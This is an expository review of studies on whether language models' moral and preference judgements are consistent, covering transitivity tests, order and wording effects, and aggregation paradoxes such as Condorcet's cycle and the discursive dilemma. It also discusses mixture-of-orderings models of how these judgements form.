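Seven stories make 21 pairs. The researchers asked five models which situation in each pair was morally worse, with the pair in one order and then in the other. Each model thus produced 12 sets of 21 answers, one for each level and order, which makes 60 sets in total. The models had to reply "1" or "2", and the researchers recorded the probability of each reply. Let P(x, y) be the probability that a model judges x worse than y. Each set faced three tests:

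- **Single ranking.** Some ranking of the seven acts exists such that P(x, y) ≥ 0.5 whenever x ranks above y. (Wasson and colleagues call this the weak utility model.)
- **High certainty.** The same, but with P(x, y) ≥ 0.9.
- **Mixture of orderings.** The probabilities are those of a model that draws a ranking at random each time and answers from it: P(x, y) = the sum of the weights *w*ᵣ of all rankings *r* that place x above y, where the weights are not negative and add up to 1. (This is the general random utility model.)

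A mixture of orderings limits how far the probabilities can conflict. If x ranks above y in 90% of draws and y above z in 90%, both must hold in at least 80% of draws, and in all of those x ranks above z. In general,

P(x, z) ≥ P(x, y) + P(y, z) − 1.

For seven acts, this condition is necessary but not sufficient, so the researchers used a computer to check whether any weights on the 5,040 possible rankings reproduced the 21 probabilities.

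A set of probabilities can pass the single-ranking test and fail the mixture test, or the reverse. If P(x, y) and P(y, z) are both 1 and P(x, z) is 0.5, a single ranking fits but no mixture does, because a mixture would require P(x, z) to be 1. Goldstein's four rankings form a mixture whose most likely answers are cyclic, so no single ranking fits them.

| Model | Single ranking | High certainty | Mixture |
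|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.2 | 10 | 6 | 5 |
| DeepSeek V3.2 | 9 | 0 | 5 |
| Grok 4.1 Fast | 7 | 1 | 3 |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 6 | 0 | 0 |
| Llama 4 Maverick | 4 | 1 | 0 |
| All (of 60 sets) | 36 | 8 | 13 |

(Sets passed, out of 12 for each model.)

Wasson and colleagues conclude that the models' moral rankings are weak or unstable. This is rather harsh on the evidence of transitivity alone. The models' answers fit a single ranking in 60% of the sets, whereas random answers would do so 0.24% of the time, because only 5,040 of the 2,097,152 possible patterns of 21 answers fit a ranking. Most of the failures were also small. The published results list 39 intransitive groups of three acts among the 2,100 in the 60 sets (35 per set), or about 1.9%, compared with the 25% expected from random answers. In 15 of the 24 sets that failed, only one group of three was intransitive, and reversing a single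 answer would have produced a ranking.

The effect of presentation order is more serious. The table shows Grok's two rankings of the acts at the fourth level of severity, from worst to least bad. Both sets passed the single-ranking test.

| Place | One order | Opposite order |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | Running over a squirrel on purpose | Cancelling a blind date on seeing the woman |
| 2 | Eating pizza off a dead body | Ignoring a curfew |
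| 3 | Telling a girlfriend she must convert | Supporting a rival team's bake sale |
| 4 | Cheating at cards | Cheating at cards |
| 5 | Ignoring a curfew | Telling a girlfriend she must convert |
| 6 | Cancelling a blind date on seeing the woman | Running over a squirrel on purpose |
| 7 | Supporting a rival team's bake sale | Eating pizza off a dead body |

The two rankings disagree about 18 of the 21 pairs. In those pairs, Grok favoured the same number, "1" or "2", regardless of which act it stood for. Its only pass on the high-certainty test has the same flaw. In that set, Grok ranked the ambassador's jokes as the worst of seven acts and a man blocking his wife from leaving home as the least bad. With the order reversed, it ranked the man's act as the worst and the jokes as the least bad.

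Reversing the order changed the ranking, or the list of intransitive groups, in 26 of 30 cases (five models at six levels). For GPT-5.2 and DeepSeek, both orders produced a ranking in nine cases, and the two rankings differed on at most three pairs. For Grok, Gemini and Llama 4, both orders produced a ranking in five cases, and the two rankings differed on 17 to 20 pairs. These five cases account for ten of the 36 passes on the single-ranking test, and those ten passes are weak evidence of how the models compare the acts.

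A few contradictions appeared in both orders. At the second level, GPT-5.2 and DeepSeek both gave intransitive judgements about the same three acts in either order: interrupting a mayor's speech, telling a woman that she looks like her overweight bulldog, and a former US general declaring that he would never buy an American product. Llama 4 had one such group of acts at the first level and another at the fourth. Sensitivity to order does not explain these cycles, but they could arise because the models judge the acts about equally bad.

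All these answers come from the first token of the reply, with reasoning switched off. Wasson and colleagues note that models sometimes reach a different conclusion when they can elaborate before answering, and they leave open whether reasoning would make the rankings more transitive.

### Averaged rankings and human rankings

Wasson and colleagues then averaged each model's 12 sets, as many studies of moral judgement do. Four of the five models now passed both the single-ranking and the mixture tests. Gemini passed the mixture test on average, although it had failed it in all 12 sets. All four passing models ranked violations of physical care as the worst and disloyalty as the least bad, and GPT-5.2 and Gemini had identical rankings. However, the averaged rankings of Gemini, DeepSeek and Grok match none of their individual sets. Wasson and colleagues say the same of GPT-5.2, but their detailed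 results show its averaged ranking in both of its sets at the fourth level.

The average of probabilities that pass the mixture test always passes too, but an average can also pass when the probabilities behind it fail. For example, a model may be certain of one cycle when a question lists the acts in one order, and certain of the opposite cycle when the order changes. Its probabilities then average 0.5 for every pair, the same as if it had picked one of all the possible rankings at random.

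Even the shared ranking is weaker evidence of moral priorities than it seems, because the acts at a given level were not equally severe. At the third level, for example, people had rated cheating in a marathon at 3.4 out of 5 and an employee joking with competitors about his company's bad year at 2.0. They rated violations of physical care as worse than disloyalty at every level, so a model could produce the two ends of the ranking by judging how bad each act was, without giving one principle priority over another.

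The study follows the design of an experiment with people reported in *(Ir)rationality of Moral Judgment* (Regenwetter, Currie and colleagues, 2025). In that experiment, the choices of all 28 participants were consistent with both a single ranking and a mixture of orderings, but the single-ranking model described them poorly when it allowed very few errors. A statistical comparison favoured the mixture, in which a person's moral preferences are uncertain but transitive at any one moment.

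People thus look more consistent than the models, with 28 passes out of 28 against 36 out of 60, but the comparison is unequal. Researchers have to estimate a person's choice probabilities from repeated answers, and their statistical tests allow for chance deviations. A model's probabilities are known exactly, so a set can fail because one probability is 0.49 instead of 0.5. Wasson and colleagues also cite the human experiment as an example of averaging over items, so the averaged models are the closer match. These models' results resemble the human ones, since four of five passed the single-ranking and mixture tests and none passed the high-certainty test.

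### Preferences in larger models

In *Utility Engineering*, Mazeika, Yin and colleagues (2025) reach a much more favourable conclusion. They asked 23 models to choose between pairs of outcomes from a list of 500, such as "You receive a pet parrot" and "AIs gain the legal right to own property". They asked about each selected pair in both orders, usually ten times, and combined the answers. Then they sampled groups of three outcomes and estimated how often the preferences formed a cycle. The rate fell steeply as models became more capable, to below 1% for the largest.

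They also tested whether one scale could account for all of a model's choices. In their statistical model, the value of each outcome *x* varies around an average μ(*x*) with variance σ²(*x*), and the probability of preferring *x* to *y* is

P(x ≻ y) = Φ( (μ(x) − μ(y)) / √(σ²(x) + σ²(y)) ),

where Φ turns the standardised gap between the averages into a probability. If the averages are equal, the probability is 0.5. If the gap is one unit and the square root in the formula is also 1, it is 0.84. The researchers fitted the averages and variances to some of the choices and predicted others. The predictions were more accurate for larger models. The scale also had some bearing on free-form answers: asked, for example, which painting they would save from a fire, the largest models named their highest-valued option more than 60% of the time.

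Few of these preferences are moral verdicts. Someone may prefer a car to a parrot without thinking that either is morally better. Still, the cycle rate of under 1% is fairly close to the 1.9% in the moral comparisons, so the two sets of results conflict less than the conclusions drawn from them.

The larger disagreement is about presentation order. Mazeika and colleagues treat a model that answers "A" in both orders as indifferent between the two options, so they combine the orders. GPT-4o, for instance, chose "A" in both orders when offered $3,000 or a car. It consistently took the money when the sum was $10,000 and the car when the sum was $1,000. Someone who valued the car at around $3,000 might behave the same way if forced to choose. Combining the orders also made the fitted scale better at predicting other choices.

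This explanation works well for close choices. For Grok, it would mean the model was indifferent between nearly all of the seven acts, including running over a squirrel and supporting a bake sale. Grok would then not be contradicting itself, but it would have almost no moral ranking of the acts. Whether a model is indifferent or contradicting itself, a user who asks only once gets a definite answer, with no sign that the other order would have reversed it.

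### The same conflict told differently

People seldom ask a chatbot to compare two one-sentence misdeeds. They describe a quarrel and ask who was wrong. van Nuenen and Sachdeva (2026), in *The Fragility Of Moral Judgment In Large Language Models*, used 2,939 such accounts from a Reddit forum where people ask whether they have behaved badly. They had a language model write eleven altered versions of each, some 30,000 in all, of three kinds:

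- surface edits, such as changing the weather or removing a sentence
- changes of point of view, which retold the story in the third person, or in the first person without the forum's style
- persuasive additions, such as "Most people I talked to say I overreacted"

Four models then gave verdicts. They could blame the narrator, the other party, both or neither, or decline to judge.

A model may also change its verdict on an unaltered story because of sampling. To measure this, the researchers ran every original story three times and counted how often the three verdicts were not all the same. They compared the majority verdict with the verdict on each altered version.

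| Model | Three runs not identical | Changed by surface edits | Changed by point of view | Changed by persuasion |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4.1 | 3.9% | 7.3% | 17.2% | 12.1% |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | 6.2% | 7.1% | 22.8% | 10.7% |
| Qwen2.5 72B | 9.8% | 7.6% | 30.2% | 10.0% |
| DeepSeek V3 | 13.4% | 8.2% | 27.0% | 10.6% |

Van Nuenen and Sachdeva conclude that the surface edits had no more effect than random variation. However, the first two columns of figures are not quite comparable, because three runs have more chances to disagree with each other than a single new verdict has to differ from the majority. If two verdicts are competing, sampling alone should make a new verdict differ from the majority roughly a third to two thirds as often as the three runs disagree. For GPT-4.1 that is 1.3% to 2.6%, well below the 7.3% for surface edits. For DeepSeek it is 4.5% to 8.9%, which includes the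 8.2% for surface edits. So surface edits probably do affect the steadier models a little.

Changing the point of view affected verdicts far more than sampling did in every model. Third-person versions changed 27.3% of verdicts and first-person versions changed 21.3%. Both versions tended to shift blame from one party to both parties or neither. The researchers also adapted their instructions to the new form of the story, so part of the effect may come from the change in instructions.

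Rearranging the instructions was enough to change many verdicts. On 100 unaltered stories, asking for the explanation before the verdict changed 22.8% of verdicts. Moving the same instructions into the system prompt, a separate message in which developers tell a model how to behave, changed 22.5%, ranging from 11% for Claude to 39% for GPT-4.1. When the models received only the story, with no request for a verdict, their replies matched the original verdict less than half the time. Some of that difference comes from classification, because another language model had to sort these free-form replies into the five verdicts, and two people doing the same task agreed on only 66% of a sample.

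Across all eleven alterations, 12.4% of verdicts changed, and 58% of those changes (about 7% of all verdicts) reversed whether the narrator was to blame. Verdicts were most likely to change for stories that a model also judged differently from one run to the next, which suggests that many of these stories were close calls.

### Reworded questions about values

Earlier work on public controversies found more stability. In *Are Large Language Models Consistent over Value-laden Questions?*, Moore, Deshpande and Yang (2024) compiled 8,005 questions on more than 300 topics, such as euthanasia, women's rights and Thanksgiving, or 3,793 questions on 180 topics without translations. They compared a model's answers across rewordings of a question, different questions on one topic, multiple-choice and open-ended versions, and translations between English, Chinese, German and Japanese.

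Their score measures how far a model's answer probabilities lie, on average, from a common centre. It is 0 if the probabilities never change and at most about 0.46 for yes-or-no questions. Models with at least 34 billion parameters (the numbers that training adjusts) were at least as consistent as the 165 human participants. Across questions on one topic, the average was 0.29 for people and 0.19 for Llama 3 70B. The model scored 0 on women's rights but about 0.4 on euthanasia, and people's scores varied similarly across topics.

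The score favours models in two ways. The researchers had probabilities for the models but only yes-or-no answers from people, so a person who goes from slightly in favour to slightly against is counted as changing completely, while the same shift in a model barely affects its score. Also, a model that gives yes and no equal probability on every question gets a perfect score of 0, even though it favours neither answer. This may help explain why the pretrained version of Llama 3 scored better, at 0.12, than the version with post-training.

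Different questions on one topic do not always need the same answer. Moore and colleagues point out that someone might oppose euthanasia morally but not legally. Their results for rewordings of the same question are therefore better evidence of whether models contradict themselves than their results for different questions on a topic. The large models also did about as well as people on rewordings.

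### Verdicts and stated principles

Testing whether a verdict follows from a principle is harder, because someone has to decide what the principle implies. Nokhiz, Ruwanpathirana and Nissenbaum (2026), in *Incoherent by Design?*, tried to do this with formal logic. They wrote four scenarios, including one about lying to a mother with dementia who keeps asking for her dead husband. For each scenario they wrote nine questions, three in the style of each of three schools of ethics: deontology, which judges acts by rules and duties; utilitarianism, by their results; and virtue ethics, by the character they express. Three models gave 108 replies. With help from Gemini, the researchers translated the replies into logical statements and looked for conflicts between replies that shared a scenario and a school.

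Nokhiz and colleagues report contradiction rates of up to 78%, but that maximum comes from a single combination, deontology and the mother with dementia, where seven of nine pairs of replies conflicted. Across all combinations, the rates in their tables correspond to 19 conflicts among 108 pairs, or about 18%. Each model gave only three replies per combination, so a single conflict changes its rate by 33 points. The models were also small, with 7 to 20 billion parameters.

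The translation into logic is a bigger problem. In one of the pairs about the mother, Llama 3.1 8B wrote in one reply that the moral correctness of the choice depended on motivations and consequences, and in another that it depended on weighing honesty against protecting her from harm, and on long-term consequences. The researchers found that the two logical statements "do not completely align", but both replies could be true, so they do not contradict each other. The questions also differed in substance. In one, lying to the mother violated the duty to be truthful, while in the other, telling her the truth put a rule above the duty to protect her. Both questions ended with "Is this morally correct?"

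In another pair, about library funding, one reply said that spreading money among small branches was morally correct. The other said that favouring busy branches "could be considered morally justifiable" from a utilitarian perspective. The replies conflict only if "morally correct" means "obligatory", which is how the researchers translated it. If it means "permissible", both policies can be acceptable. The experiment gives examples of models shifting their emphasis with the question, but its rates don't reliably estimate how often models contradict their principles. Wasson and colleagues cite earlier work with more direct evidence, which found that models' self-reported values did not predict their later judgements.

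### When a changed verdict is a contradiction

A model that changes its moral verdict contradicts itself only if nothing relevant has changed. The severity of two acts is relevant to which is worse, but the order in which a question lists them never is. A model can consistently judge unfairness worse than disloyalty at one level of severity and the reverse at another, because the two pairs describe different acts. Wasson and colleagues treat a change of verdict between severity levels as possibly reasonable, but count it as a fault when only the order of the acts changes.

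People's judgements should often change with context. *A moral trade-off system produces intuitive judgments that are rational and coherent* describes an experiment on a war dilemma in which subjects decided how many civilians to sacrifice to save soldiers. Compared with a case where nobody was a willing participant, the researchers expected subjects to sacrifice at least as many civilians if the civilians were willing, and no more if only the soldiers were. Giving the same number in all three cases would satisfy these predictions. Sacrificing fewer civilians when they were willing, or more when only the soldiers were, would be incoherent by the logic of consent.

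Many of the altered Reddit stories are harder to classify. One narrator had questioned his girlfriend's decision to drink caffeinated tea, which makes her anxious. Three of the four models at first blamed nobody. When the researchers replaced his closing question with "I don't think I did anything wrong here", three models blamed him. His behaviour towards her is the same in both versions, so a verdict on that alone should not change. But a reader might reasonably take the new sentence as a sign that he had been dismissive of her. The persuasive additions are therefore a poor test of contradiction. Retelling a story in the third person is a better test, though still imperfect, since readers may trust a neutral report more than one side's account of a quarrel.

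Some inconsistency may be desirable. In Stanford HAI's *Can AI Hold Consistent Values?* (2024), Jared Moore says models should often "represent a distribution of ideas" rather than always take the same position. A model can do this within one reply, for example by setting out the main views on euthanasia. If it gives one user a firm yes and another a firm no because their questions listed the options in different orders, neither user learns that there is more than one view.

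## When each source is consistent but the sources disagree

A language model learns from the writing of millions of people, who disagree about morals, jokes and sometimes facts. Even if each person's views were consistent, a model that combined them could contradict itself.

Zhang, Zhu and colleagues (2024), in *Transcendence*, analyse a simple version of this situation. A model learns from *k* experts by imitating their answers, and each question goes to an expert chosen at random. With unlimited data, the model's probability for answer *y* to question *x* becomes the average of the experts' probabilities:

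P(*y* | *x*) = (1/*k*) Σᵢ Pᵢ(*y* | *x*).

If 60% of the experts would answer yes, the model answers yes with probability 0.6.

The answer a user sees also depends on the *temperature*, a setting that controls how strongly sampling favours the likelier answers. At a temperature of 1, the model draws answers according to their probabilities. Near 0, it almost always gives the most likely one, which amounts to a majority vote among the experts. Zhang and colleagues prove that a model sampled at 1 cannot do better on average than its best expert, but a majority vote can, because it cancels out individual mistakes. They also trained small models on online chess games, and those trained only on games by players rated up to 1000 or up to 1300 played at about 1500 when the temperature was close to 0. *A Taxonomy of Transcendence* (2025) adds that this works as long as the experts' errors are uncorrelated.

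The vote takes place separately on each question, however, and a majority that is sensible on every single question can be contradictory across several.

### The voting paradox

Suppose that a model has learned from three equally common kinds of guidebook, which rank Rome, New York and Madrid as holiday destinations.

| Guidebook's ranking | Rome or New York? | New York or Madrid? | Madrid or Rome? |
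|---|---|---|---|
| Rome, New York, Madrid | Rome | New York | Rome |
| New York, Madrid, Rome | New York | New York | Madrid |
| Madrid, Rome, New York | Rome | Madrid | Madrid |
| Majority (two thirds) | Rome | New York | Madrid |

Each guidebook's ranking is consistent, but a majority of them rank Rome above New York, New York above Madrid, and Madrid above Rome. The Marquis de Condorcet pointed out this problem with majority voting in 1785. The same paradox can produce cycles on leaderboards, where the rankings being combined come from test questions instead of authors.

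A model that always gives its most likely answer will produce this cycle every time. If it samples each answer separately, it will produce the cycle with probability (2/3)³ = 8/27 and the opposite cycle with probability (1/3)³ = 1/27. Its answers will therefore form a cycle one third of the time, more often than the 25% expected from coin flips.

### The discursive dilemma

The paradox can also arise without rankings. For example, a court must decide whether a defendant is liable for breach of contract. By law, the defendant is liable exactly when there was a valid contract (*p*) and the defendant broke it (*q*).

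| | Valid contract? (*p*) | Breach? (*q*) | Liable? (*p* and *q*) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Judge 1 | Yes | No | No |
| Judge 2 | No | Yes | No |
| Judge 3 | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Majority | Yes | Yes | No |

Each judge applies the law correctly, but a majority accepts each of the two conditions for liability and a majority rejects liability. Legal scholars call this the doctrinal paradox, and the more general problem is the *discursive dilemma*.

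List and Pettit (2002), in *Aggregating Sets of Judgments*, prove that other voting rules cannot avoid the problem either. Their theorem covers any group of two or more people who judge at least the statements *p*, *q*, "*p* and *q*", and the denial of "*p* and *q*". A voting rule turns the members' judgements into a judgement of the group on each statement. They ask for three things from the rule:

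- **Universal domain.** It works for every possible combination of members' judgements, as long as each member's own judgements are rational.
- **Anonymity.** The result stays the same if members exchange their sets of judgements.
- **Systematicity.** The group's judgement on a statement depends only on the members' judgements of that statement, and in the same way for every statement.

Judgements are "rational" if they are complete (they include each statement on the list or its denial), consistent (they never include both) and deductively closed (they include every statement on the list that follows from the others). The theorem is that no rule with the three properties described earlier always gives the group rational judgements.

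The example of the three judges shows why. Under anonymity and systematicity, whether the group accepts a statement can depend only on how many judges support it. Two judges support *p*, two support *q*, and two support the denial of "*p* and *q*". If two supporters are enough, the group is irrational because it accepts all three statements, which cannot all be true. If two are not enough, the group is still irrational because it rejects *p* but, having also rejected the denial of "*p* and *q*", must accept "*p* and *q*", which implies *p*.

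A model that gives its most likely answer to each question in a separate conversation is close to such a rule, though it is not fully anonymous because prolific authors count for more. If a single consistent view makes up more than half of the mixture on every question, the model's answers match that view and avoid the dilemma.

List and Pettit describe how groups can avoid inconsistency by giving up one of the requirements. A group can let one member decide everything, vote only on *p* and *q* and deduce the rest, or take a position only when a large majority agrees. For three statements, requiring more than two thirds guarantees consistency, because fewer than a third of the members then reject each accepted statement, so at least one member accepts them all. A language model could similarly answer from one author's point of view, work out the third answer from the first two, or decline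 to answer when its probabilities are close.

List (2002), in *A Possibility Theorem on Aggregation Over Multiple Interconnected Propositions*, proves that the dilemma also disappears if people can be lined up so that, for each statement, all its supporters are on one side and all its opponents on the other. With an odd number of people, the majority then agrees with the person in the middle on every statement. That person is consistent, so the majority is too. Sources that differ only in how far left or right they are would therefore not make a model's favoured answers contradictory.

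### Two answers and three answers

Grandi (2018), in *The Common Structure of Paradoxes in Aggregation Theory*, shows that the guidebooks' disagreement has the same structure as the judges'. The three judges voted "yes, yes, yes", "no, yes, no" and "yes, no, no". The guidebooks' rankings give the same three sets of answers to whether Rome beats New York, whether New York beats Madrid and whether Rome beats Madrid.

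He also proves that majority voting preserves a consistency requirement exactly when the requirement breaks down into conditions that each involve at most two answers. If every source accepts at least one of two statements, the shares of sources that accept each one add up to at least 100%, so they cannot both be below half. With three statements, all three shares can be as low as a third, so the majority can reject every statement.

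The swap and negation tests each compare only two answers. If a model draws on the same mixture of consistent sources for both questions, its *most likely* answers therefore cannot fail these tests. Gemini 2.5 Flash gave contradictory majority answers about the Ajay River and the Salar de Arizaro, so either it drew on different mixtures for the two questions or the contradictions have some other cause.

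Sampled answers can contradict each other even when every source is consistent. Suppose that 60% of sources say X is larger than Y and 40% say the reverse, and that the model answers yes to "Is X larger than Y?" with probability 0.6 and to "Is Y larger than X?" with probability 0.4. If it samples the two answers separately, it answers yes to both with probability 0.6 × 0.4 = 0.24 and no to both with probability 0.4 × 0.6 = 0.24. The answers therefore contradict each other 48% of the time, compared with 50% for coin flips. In general, if a share *s* of the sources is on one side, the rate is 2*s*(1 − *s*), which is still 18% when 90% of the sources agree.

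The table compares three ways of answering. The figures are the chances of a contradiction.

| How the model answers | Swapped pair, 60% against 40% | Three guidebooks | Three judges |
|---|---|---|---|
| From one source for all the questions | 0% | 0% | 0% |
| With a separate draw for each question | 48% | 33% | 48% |
| With the most likely answer to each question | 0% | 100% | 100% |

Lowering the temperature removes the contradiction in the swapped pair but makes the other two certain.

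### How often majorities conflict

The guidebooks and judges are chosen to produce a contradiction. If each of three guidebooks had one of the six possible rankings, chosen at random, only 12 of the 216 combinations, or 5.6%, would give a cyclic majority. As the number of guidebooks grows, the figure approaches 8.8%.

Adding more sources does not necessarily make the majority view consistent. Suppose that each of many judges accepts *p* with probability 0.6 and *q* with probability 0.6, independently. A majority will probably accept each statement, but only about 36% of the judges will accept both, so the majority will probably reject "*p* and *q*". This contradiction becomes more likely as the number of judges grows. If the probabilities are 0.8 instead, about 64% accept both, and adding judges makes the contradiction less likely. Liu and Xia (2021), in *The Smoothed Likelihood of Doctrinal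 Paradox*, prove a general version that allows judges' underlying views to be correlated. Under mild conditions, the highest possible probability of the paradox among *n* judges is zero, shrinks exponentially as *n* grows, shrinks like 1/√*n*, or does not shrink towards zero.

Wenmackers, Vanpoucke and Douven (2014) report a much more reassuring figure in *Probability of Inconsistencies in Theory Revision*. In their model, people revise their beliefs by averaging the beliefs of others who think much as they do, and they end up with an inconsistent set less than 2% of the time. But the model represents a person's beliefs as a list of possible states of the world, and averaging decides which states stay on the list. The result is inconsistent only if every state is ruled out, whereas separate votes on *p*, *q* and "*p* and *q*" produce inconsistencies much more easily.

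### Averaging keeps probabilities coherent

Mixing alone does not make probabilities incoherent. Suppose that each source *i* has coherent probabilities and a weight *w*ᵢ in the mixture. For two events A and B that cannot both happen,

P(A or B) = Σ *w*ᵢPᵢ(A or B) = Σ *w*ᵢ(Pᵢ(A) + Pᵢ(B)) = P(A) + P(B),

so the average obeys the same law as each source. If one source gives rain a probability of 0.9 and another gives it 0.3, their averages for rain and no rain are 0.6 and 0.4, which add up to 1. The three judges' votes also become coherent if we treat them as probabilities, with 2/3 for *p*, 2/3 for *q* and 1/3 for both. No set of bets at those prices makes a guaranteed profit.

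The contradiction arises when the model has to turn these probabilities into yes-or-no answers. Yes to *p*, yes to *q* and no to "*p* and *q*" are each more likely to be right than the opposite answer, but all three can't be right at once.

A probability that a model states in its reply is a single answer. If the model repeats the first source's figure for rain and the second source's figure for no rain, it will state 0.9 and 0.7, even though its internal average is coherent. Mixing could contribute to the incoherence that Andrews and Sarkar measured, because their models stated probabilities in separate sessions.

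The argument assumes that the weights are the same for every question. Zhang and colleagues similarly assume that every expert could receive any question, which they acknowledge is a simplification. Real authors write about what interests them, so the texts that bear on one question may come from different people than those that bear on a related question. In that case, even the model's underlying probabilities can be incoherent.

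### A limit on cycles

Sampling from a mixture of orderings can produce cycles, but only up to a point. Any ranking of A, B and C agrees with at most two of the statements "A over B", "B over C" and "C over A", since all three together form a cycle. The same is therefore true on average, and in any mixture

P(A over B) + P(B over C) + P(C over A) ≤ 2.

The guidebooks reach this limit exactly, with 2/3 + 2/3 + 2/3. If a model chose each way round with probability 0.9, the sum would be 2.7, and no mixture of consistent sources could account for it. (This is the condition from the moral comparisons in another form, because P(C over A) is 1 − P(A over C).)

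For up to five items, checking every group of three in both directions is enough to decide whether some mixture of rankings fits. Larger sets need further conditions, and *Extended Formulations for Order Polytopes through Network Flows* (2017) reports doubts that anyone can find a manageable complete list of these conditions for every number of items. Checking every possible ranking by computer was feasible for the seven moral acts but is not for 50 items, which have about 3 × 10⁶⁴ rankings. Researchers therefore have to fit a statistical model with a few rankings and see how well it fits.

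### Fifty items and up to five orderings

Chawla, Thompson and Young (2026), in *Multiple latent orderings better predict language model preferences*, did this with seven open models of 7 to 35 billion parameters. They used four tasks with 50 items each:

- which of two US cities has more people
- which of two radioactive isotopes has the longer half-life
- which of two jokes is funnier
- which of two people a runaway car should sacrifice, from the Moral Machine, a large online experiment on dilemmas for self-driving cars

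Each model compared all 1,225 pairs several times. The researchers used four wordings of the instructions, presented each pair in both orders, and labelled the items with random letters. For models that reasoned before answering, the researchers recorded only the final choice.

They first tested whether a single noisy ranking could explain the choices. In the standard version of this idea, each item has a score, the model adds random noise to both scores, and it picks the item with the higher total. If the noise has the same distribution for every item, the probabilities obey *strong stochastic transitivity*. Whenever A beats B and B beats C at least half the time, A must beat C at least as often as in the more one-sided of those two comparisons:

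P(A over C) ≥ max(P(A over B), P(B over C)).

For each task and model, Chawla and colleagues calculated the average shortfall from this condition. They then simulated 1,000 sets of answers from the best-fitting single ranking to see how large a shortfall chance would produce. The real shortfall was larger in nearly every case. To check whether changes in wording or order explained this, they repeated the test within each combination of wording and order. The excess remained statistically significant throughout, but ranged from 0.0002 for Qwen 3.6 35B on city populations to 0.092 for OLMo 3 7B on the Moral Machine.

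In one example, GPT-OSS 20B preferred to sacrifice a male athlete rather than a male executive, the executive rather than an old woman, and the old woman rather than the athlete. This is a real cycle because no single ranking of the three people could make all of these the model's usual choices.

Most failures of the strong condition are weaker evidence, and the test rules out less than Chawla and colleagues conclude. They say that no single ranking fits under any noise of the kind they consider, including the statistical model that Mazeika and colleagues used. But that model can break the strong condition because it lets the amount of noise differ between items. Suppose that A, B and C have average values of 1, 0 and −0.5, with variances of 0.5, 0.5 and 8.5. A then beats B with probability 0.84 but beats C with probability only 0.69, because C's value varies so much, even though there is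 a single ranking and no cycle.

### How many orderings the mixture model found

Chawla and colleagues then fitted a model with up to five orderings. For each comparison, the mixture model draws ordering *k* with probability π*ₖ*. It then flips a coin with probability α*ₖ*, and otherwise chooses by the difference between the two items' scores θ in that ordering:

P(*i* over *j*) = Σ*ₖ* π*ₖ* [α*ₖ*/2 + (1 − α*ₖ*) / (1 + e^−(θ*ᵢₖ* − θ*ⱼₖ*))].

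The researchers include the coin flip because language models sometimes generate statements that they are choosing at random. They summarise the weights with an effective number of orderings, exp(−Σ π*ₖ* log π*ₖ*), which is 1 if one ordering has all the weight and 2 if two share it equally.

| Model | Moral Machine | Half-lives | Jokes | City populations |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-R1 14B | 4.89 | 4.08 | 1.64* | 2.99 |
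| GPT-OSS 20B | 3.86 | 1.99 | 2.00 | 2.18 |
| Gemma 3 12B | 1.93 | 1.00 | 1.00 | 1.00 |
| Gemma 4 31B | 1.00 | 1.00 | 3.12 | 1.00 |
| OLMo 3 7B | 2.43 | 1.00 | 3.49* | 4.86 |
| Qwen 2.5 14B | 2.81* | 4.48 | 1.88 | 3.03 |
| Qwen 3.6 35B | 2.85 | 2.97* | 1.00 | 1.11 |
| People | 2.57 | – | – | – |

(* The fitting procedure did not settle reliably.)

The highest figures may be unreliable because, in tests on artificial data, the procedure recovered up to four orderings well but did worse with five, which was the most it could find.

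Some of the orderings of whom to save on the Moral Machine have a recognisable meaning. Gemma 4 31B has a single ordering, which ranks children and pregnant women high and executives and criminals low. People's choices split into three orderings. The largest, with 59% of the weight, resembles Gemma 4's. The second, with 26%, ranks law-abiding people of high status, such as doctors and executives, above children and pregnant women. The third, with 15%, is unrelated to Gemma 4's. Gemma 3 12B's two orderings are harder to interpret, since one ranks pregnant women high but children in strollers low.

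A single overall ranking hides these differences. Chawla and colleagues found that some pairs of models had similar overall rankings even though some of their separate orderings differed, and that other pairs showed the reverse.

The number of orderings does not measure accuracy. OLMo 3 7B has a single ordering of half-lives. Chawla and colleagues suggest that models with little knowledge of a subject may settle on one uninformative ranking, while partial knowledge leads to several kinds of confusion.

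To check whether the extra orderings were only fitting noise, the researchers hid all the answers about a fifth of the pairs, fitted the model to the rest and predicted the hidden answers. They did this five times. In most cases, the mixture predicted the hidden answers at least as well as a single ordering did. The gains were largest on half-lives and the Moral Machine, and small or absent on jokes and city populations. Chawla and colleagues attribute this to models having close to one ordering on those last two tasks, but their counts include 4.86 orderings for OLMo on populations and 3.12 for Gemma 4 on jokes. If those extra orderings do not improve the predictions, they are poorly supported.

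The mixture also does not explain the results in eight of the 28 combinations of model and task. It found only one ordering in each, although the first test had rejected a single noisy ranking in all eight. Something other than several orderings must explain those rejections, such as noise that differs between items.

### Denver's two positions

Denver is the 19th largest city in the United States. DeepSeek-R1 14B's choices fit a mixture of orderings. Two of these, with a combined weight of 41%, place Denver third, while the ordering with the most weight places it 41st. Chawla and colleagues call this "structured confusion", meaning persistent mistakes about particular items rather than random errors spread evenly. The strong condition was broken in 13.8% of groups of three cities that included Denver, compared with 5.7% of all groups.

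Suppose, to simplify, that the other 59% of the weight always places Denver 41st and that every ordering has the remaining cities in the right order. Phoenix and Boston both rank between third and 41st, and Phoenix is larger. The model therefore always picks Phoenix over Boston, and it picks each of them over Denver 59% of the time. The strong condition requires it to pick Phoenix over Denver at least as often as it picks Phoenix over Boston, so 59% is far below the required 100%.

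Yet the most likely answers are consistent, and rank Phoenix first, Boston second and Denver third. Denver is larger than Boston, so the answer that puts Boston ahead of Denver is wrong. A cycle appears only when the answers are sampled. The model then picks Phoenix over Boston, Boston over Denver and Denver over Phoenix with probability 1 × 0.59 × 0.41, or about 24%.

### Why so few moral choices fitted a mixture

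These results are logically compatible with those of Wasson and colleagues, who found that only 13 of 60 sets of moral choices fitted any mixture of orderings. Wasson and colleagues asked whether some mixture reproduces the probabilities exactly, while Chawla and colleagues asked whether a mixture predicts choices better than one ordering does. A mixture can predict choices better than one ordering without reproducing the probabilities exactly.

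The two papers also use different criteria for a single ranking. Suppose that a model picks A over B with probability 0.9, B over C with probability 0.6 and A over C with probability 0.7. Wasson and colleagues would count this as a single ranking of A, then B, then C, because the model picks the higher-ranked option in each pair with a probability of at least 0.5. Chawla and colleagues would count it as evidence against a single ranking, because the model is less likely to pick A over C than A over B. This difference helps explain why Wasson and colleagues conclude that a single ranking usually describes the models' transitive choices best, while Chawla and colleagues conclude that several orderings do.

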